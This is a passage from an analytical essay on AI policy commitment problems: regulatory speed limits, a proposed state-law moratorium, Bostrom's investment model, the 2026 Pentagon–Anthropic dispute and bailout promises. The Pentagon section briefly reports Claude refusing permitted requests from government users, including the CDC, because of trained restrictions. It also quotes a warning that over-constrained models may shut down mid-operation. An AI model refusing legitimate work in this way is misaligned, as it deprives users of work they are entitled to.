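A government could also limit how quickly a technology grows while nobody knows whether it is harmful. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, looked for a limit that the regulator would still want to apply later, so that it would not need to bind itself.

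The model has one regulator and one firm. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and society gains from scaling it up only if it is beneficial and loses if it is harmful. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures an outsized share of the gains or escapes some of the harm. It may also know more than the regulator. Both learn about the technology by scaling it up, which is irreversible, and by waiting, which delays any benefits. The two kinds of learning can interact, as when a side effect appears only after enough time has passed.

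An adaptive speed limit caps how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period, and the regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator finds the cap by working out what scale it would choose at each date if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. The firm pays nothing for any scale up to the cap and faces an infinite penalty above it.

For example, suppose the possible scales are 0, 1 and 10, over two years. Each unit of scale gains society 1 a year if the technology is beneficial and loses it 2 a year if it is harmful, and the chance that it is beneficial is 60 percent. Only a year at scale 1 or more reveals which it is. Operating at 10 in both years would lose society 4 on average. Starting at 1, and moving to 10 in the second year only if the technology proves beneficial, would gain it 5, so the regulator sets the cap to follow that path. A firm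 that bore only a quarter of the harm would earn 8 on average by going straight to 10 and 6.2 by starting at 1, so it would go straight to 10 if there were no cap.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy offers a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however much it likes risk. In the example the guarantee is 5. A firm that knows no more than the regulator goes up to the cap, and society gets exactly 5. A better-informed firm may stay below the cap, but society is no worse off when it does, because the firm likes risk more than society does. If the firm's own tests show at the start that the technology is harmful, it stays at 0 and spares society two years of harm at scale 1.

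They also prove that, when the number of possible scales is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with this guarantee. In the second year, the regulator recalculates the best scale and gets the one it had planned, 10 after good news and 1 after bad. The plan contains no threat meant only to influence the firm in the first year, whereas on the flood plain, refusing to build the dam served only to keep people away.

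Other policies can have the same worst-case guarantee, but only if they use the same cap and don't make reaching it more expensive for the firm than stopping below it. A tax that rises with scale breaks the second condition. If the technology has proved beneficial but the firm earns only 0.5 per unit, a tax of 0.6 per unit stops the firm from growing, and society loses the benefit.

A penalty for staying below the cap, or a reward for reaching it, satisfies the condition, but the regulator would later want to remove it. Suppose that the public evidence in the second year is encouraging, while the firm's private tests show that the technology is harmful. The firm would lose 5 at scale 10 and 0.5 at scale 1, so it would stay at 1. A reward of 5 for reaching the cap would lead it to expand to 10, raising society's loss that year from 2 to 20. The regulator can only gain by removing this or any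 other such payment, so only a cap without penalties or rewards is left.

### What the speed limit takes for granted

The result depends heavily on the penalty being infinite. The firm in the example would gain 1.8 by rushing, so if the regulator caught one breach in five, a finite fine would have to exceed 9 to deter it. The regulator would also have to be willing to collect the fine. In the model, collecting it does not harm society, because payments do not enter the regulator's objective. In practice, a fine large enough to deter a leading AI company might also destroy services that people use. The theorem shows that the regulator would choose the same cap again, but not that it would punish a firm for breaking it. In deciding whether to punish, the regulator would face the same difficulty the EU had with unprepared companies.

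The theorem's definition of time consistency is also weaker than Kydland and Prescott's. A policy counts as time-consistent if no replacement would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. A regulator confident in its estimate of how its own firm behaves might therefore prefer a different policy, even one with a worse guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the regulator's goals stay the same, so it does not cover a new government that cares less about the harm.

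The model also leaves out rival states. If a foreign developer would run the same technology at scale 10 anyway, and the harm would cross borders, a cap at home would prevent less damage and still reduce domestic sales. The regulator might then raise a cap that it would have kept in a closed economy. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that their result still holds if going slowly also gives researchers time to make a harmful technology safer. They leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor and enforce them.

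### Rules that let developers rely on one another

A rule can also solve a commitment problem between developers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general developer that builds an AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue.

Suppose each unit of safety adds 4 to revenue, the two companies split this equally, and each pays the square of the number of units it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, the product has a safety level of 2, and each company earns 3. If the regulator then requires a level of 1.9 from the specialist alone, the general developer adds nothing, because the specialist must reach 1.9 anyway, and safety falls to 1.9. In one of the paper's simulations, a minimum for specialists alone lowered safety in two of three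 fields.

If the regulator instead requires 2 units from the general developer and a final level of 4 from the specialist, each adds 2 units and earns 4. Even without the law, both companies would have liked this arrangement, but neither could trust the other to do its part.

The model assumes that the regulator won't change its rules. The minimums are set in advance, from outside the model, and enforced with strict penalties. If the regulator dropped the specialist's minimum after the general developer had paid for its 2 units, the specialist would add only 1. The general developer would earn 2, less than with no regulation, while the specialist would earn 5 and so has a reason to lobby for the change. The EU's postponement followed a similar pattern. Duties for general-purpose models were due to start in August 2025, while the duties the EU later delayed fall largely on companies that apply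 AI to particular uses.

### Stable rules and quick revision

A rule that nobody can change quickly will sometimes be wrong, especially for a technology that changes as fast as AI. The procedure that let the EU delay the high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus also let it ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, about eight months after the Commission first proposed the amendment.

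The Commission's first proposal, to start the duties once the standards were ready, came closer to an adaptive rule than the fixed dates did, but the Commission itself would decide when they were ready. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* objected that companies would not know when the duties applied and that the Commission could move the deadlines again. A trigger that anyone could check, such as the publication of a named standard, would still have delayed the duties if the standards were late, while leaving less room for lobbying.

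Lawmakers could also slow only the changes they expect to be pressured into making. When companies have failed to prepare for a safety duty, lawmakers face pressure to relax it, so relaxing it should require long notice, while tightening it in response to a new danger should not. After a disaster, they face pressure to withdraw a safe harbour, so a withdrawal should cover only systems released afterwards. Long notice also makes mistakes last longer. If the EU had needed two years' notice to postpone its high-risk duties, most of them would have applied in August 2026 without the standards that companies needed to comply.

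## Whether governments can commit to restraint toward AI companies

Governments may also promise not to regulate AI companies, not to expropriate them, or not to rescue them if they fail. The first two promises encourage people to invest, and the third encourages them to invest carefully. In each case, the government has more reason to break its promise once investors have spent the money.

### A ten-year promise not to regulate

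In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar American states from regulating AI for ten years. The House passed this moratorium as part of a large budget bill. The Senate Commerce Committee instead tied the moratorium to $500 million of new broadband money for the states, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed on a compromise with the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 to 1 and passed the rest of the bill by 51 to 50, Inside Privacy reports.

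Even if the moratorium had passed, a later Congress could have repealed it. Each Congress has the same power to legislate as the one before, so one Congress cannot stop a later one from repealing an ordinary law. Repeal would have needed a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house without it. A minority of senators could probably also have blocked repeal, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. These requirements would have given companies some protection, but five new Congresses would have taken office before the ten years ended.

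Suppose an AI product costs 100 to develop and earns 15 a year for ten years without state regulation, but only 5 a year with it. The developer recovers its money only if the moratorium lasts at least five years, so the moratorium must survive the new Congresses of 2027 and 2029. Once the developer has spent the 100, Congress can repeal the moratorium without losing the product, because the developer would rather earn 5 a year than withdraw it.

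The moratorium would also have restrained only the states, so Congress could have kept it and still regulated AI itself. Senator Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored the amendment that removed it, said the vote would allow work on a federal framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

A contract can protect a company better than a statute. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings banks after Congress withdrew favourable accounting rules that regulators had promised them by contract. Congress could still change the rules, but the government had to pay for breaking its promise.

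### Why a state might take over an AI company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a way to make expropriation less likely. People and governments around the world could buy shares in companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad enough abilities to transform the economy and national security. The host government would regulate these companies but promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom thinks the American arrangement of 2025 already came fairly close to this. He prefers his model to a nationalised American project, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population from ownership.

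A successful AGI company would tempt a government to take control of it, because it might earn enormous profits and become essential to national security. Its importance to national security would also give the government a justification. American defence contractors discourage interference by lobbying and by placing factories in important political districts, but an AGI company would employ few people for its size, and voters might blame it for destroying jobs elsewhere.

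Investors have to consider the risk of seizure before they know which companies will succeed. Suppose a company needs 100 and has a one in ten chance of becoming worth 2,000, so the investment is worth 200 on average. If investors think the state is more likely than not to seize the company after it succeeds, the average falls below 100 and they won't invest. If they do invest, they have already spent the money by the time the company is worth 2,000. The state can then seize the company without losing that investment, though it may lose later ones.

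### Who could undo the protections

Bostrom relies heavily on wide shareholding to deter governments from seizing AI companies. Politicians, business leaders and foreign governments that own shares would have reason to oppose a seizure because they would lose money. Members of Parliament after 1688 also had their own wealth to protect. But voters who own few shares could outnumber the shareholders. Suppose a company is worth 100 per citizen and a tenth of citizens own all of it, with 1,000 each. If the state seizes it and divides its value equally, nine in ten citizens gain 100 and the rest lose 900. In the United States, the richest 1 percent own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, by Bostrom's figures. The protection therefore depends on shareholders having more influence than their votes give them. Bostrom recognises the danger of public resentment and suggests that governments and pension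 funds hold some of the shares.

Legal barriers to a government seizing an AI company could include laws against nationalisation, treaties, and foreign holding companies that own some of the intellectual property. But Congress can repeal a law, and American courts apply a later statute even when it conflicts with an earlier treaty. Breaking the treaty would still invite claims and retaliation from the other countries. The US Constitution already requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, which makes nationalisation expensive. The Constitution gives companies much less protection against a special tax or an order about how they may use their models.

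Public pledges are the easiest protection to undo, because a president can abandon one without anybody's consent and lose only reputation. Bostrom wants leaders to repeat their pledges periodically and, ideally, put them into law. If North and Weingast are right about rulers at war, concern for reputation would do least to restrain the government when it most wanted a powerful AI system.

An AI company could put some of its property beyond its home government's reach by locating data centres abroad. The government could still order managers at home to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. With one copy, the government could run the model on domestic computers, though it would not have the foreign computing capacity. The countries hosting the data centres could also seize them, so locating them abroad would expose the company to a new risk of expropriation.

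Bostrom also suggests remote off-switches. For example, nine countries could each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signal to the American data centres, which would run only while at least four signals arrived. Any six countries could then stop them by withholding their signals. The US government could eventually remove the switches, but it would lose the use of the data centres in the meantime. That immediate loss could deter even an impatient government, as the Bank of England's dependence on interest payments helped to deter default. Investors would also have to trust the foreign governments, which could threaten a shutdown over an unrelated dispute.

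Bostrom accepts that fast AI progress may require executive officials to use their discretion, as military commanders do in the field, because legislators would not have time to write rules for each new situation. He suggests placing government representatives inside an AI company or, at the extreme, forming a public-private partnership, and says that shareholders might then need extra safeguards. A government could keep its discretion and promise to compensate shareholders for the orders it gives. That would protect their money, but not a company's ability to refuse uses of its models that it considers dangerous.

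### The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, faced such a demand from the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025, with both restrictions in force, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

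That autumn, while discussing a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

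On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the company's restrictions on its use. If Anthropic refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. Or he might force it to comply using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to accept and prioritise its orders.

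After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next day, the official who had written the case for the designation told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

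Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the maximum value of the July agreement. An ordinary customer can only threaten to take its own business elsewhere, but the government could also threaten Anthropic's business with other companies.

### Conflicting rulings

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She found that Anthropic could not see, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. They argued instead that Anthropic, which they no longer trusted, might tamper with a later version.

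On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) noted that restrictions trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether it would work as needed. Judge Gregory Katsas warned in the opinion that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

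Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the D.C. Circuit's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. If these objections are right, a company that negotiates with the government risks much more than the contract under discussion.

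The government's supporters focus on who should control military technology. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over its lawful military uses. Hegseth and Trump said that the president, not technology executives, must make military decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the government should make these decisions, but said that AI could not be used safely and reliably for some purposes.

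The principle that elected leaders should decide military uses is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose a supplier that accepts its terms, but it does not justify stopping a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. The worry about reliability is more specific to Anthropic, though the evidence for it is mixed. In one incident the government cited, the commercial version of Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the overseas operation.

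### Whether the government broke a promise

The Pentagon did not break a promise just by asking for new terms. Accepting two restrictions in one agreement did not commit it to accept them in the next, and even the California court agreed that it could choose another supplier. The government also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but did not do so. That would have come closer to expropriation, because the government would have taken control over how its agencies used Claude. If Lin is right about the motive, however, the government broke the Constitution's broader promise not to punish people for criticising it.

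Time inconsistency explains only part of the dispute. By late 2025, Anthropic had built special models for the government and gone through 18 months of security vetting, so it had more to lose than when it first agreed to supply Claude. The same administration that had accepted the restrictions in July then demanded their removal. But the administration's goals may also have changed. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require "any lawful use" in all its AI contracts, and presented this as a break with "utopian idealism" about responsible AI.

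The courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person", so the Washington law is easier to use against an American supplier. The judges also disagreed about free speech. Lin found that the government was punishing public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

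Independent courts therefore partly protected Anthropic. Lin first blocked the measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, but by then many defence contractors were already looking to stop relying on Claude. Her August ruling covered the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but did not require the Pentagon to buy anything. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, which still allows the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it.

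The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend that designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. North and Weingast expected institutions to protect property when war made a ruler's reputation unreliable, but judges who defer to the government during a war weaken that protection when companies most need it.

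On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic may also have some protection because the government wants its next model. In April 2026, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. A government that wants future models has a reason to treat their developer well, much as a king who needed another loan had a reason to repay the last one. But the same need could lead the government to use the Defense Production Act, especially if no other company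 could supply an equivalent.

### A promise not to rescue

In November 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. OpenAI's finance chief had just suggested that the government might guarantee some of the industry's borrowing, and then withdrew the suggestion. Sacks argued that the United States had at least five leading AI developers, so others would replace any that failed.

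His argument works if one developer fails alone. If its failure would cost the economy 5 and a rescue would cost 8, the government does better to refuse. But if all five failed together and brought down their lenders and suppliers, the damage might be 100 and a rescue might cost 40. The government would then want to rescue them, whatever it had said. As on the flood plain, each company is safer taking a risk that many others are also taking.

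Lenders charge a risky company less interest if they expect the government to rescue it. If a company has a 10 percent chance of failing and repaying nothing, a lender needs about 11 percent interest to break even. If the lender thinks the government would repay the loan in eight out of ten such failures, about 2 percent is enough. A company that could afford only 5 percent can then borrow and build, which leaves the economy with more debt and makes a rescue more likely.

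People who doubt the White House's promise argue that AI investment has become too important to the economy for the government to let it fail. A sudden stop would hurt construction firms, chipmakers and everyone whose savings depend on technology shares. The economist Jason Furman, who advised President Obama, replied that AI companies are not banks. A bank's failure can stop payments and set off runs on other banks. When an AI company goes bankrupt, its shareholders lose their money, but a new owner can run its data centres and models.

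AI companies' borrowing weakens Furman's reply, because banks and other lenders may suffer losses even if the companies are not banks. The government could still protect bank deposits and payments without rescuing the AI companies, letting the companies' shareholders and bondholders take their losses.

A promise not to rescue AI companies would be more believable if the government first made their failure less damaging. Regulators could require banks to hold more capital against loans to AI companies and limit how much each bank lends to the industry. Developers could prepare bankruptcy plans that would keep essential services running during a sale. The Pentagon could avoid depending on a single supplier. Each measure would give the government less to gain from a rescue.

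A law against bailouts would help less, because Congress could repeal it in a crisis. On 29 September 2008, the House rejected a $700 billion rescue of the financial system, and it approved a revised version four days later.

The wide shareholding Bostrom discusses could also make a bailout harder to refuse. If pension funds and millions of savers owned shares in the leading AI companies, more people would oppose a government seizure, but more would also demand a bailout.
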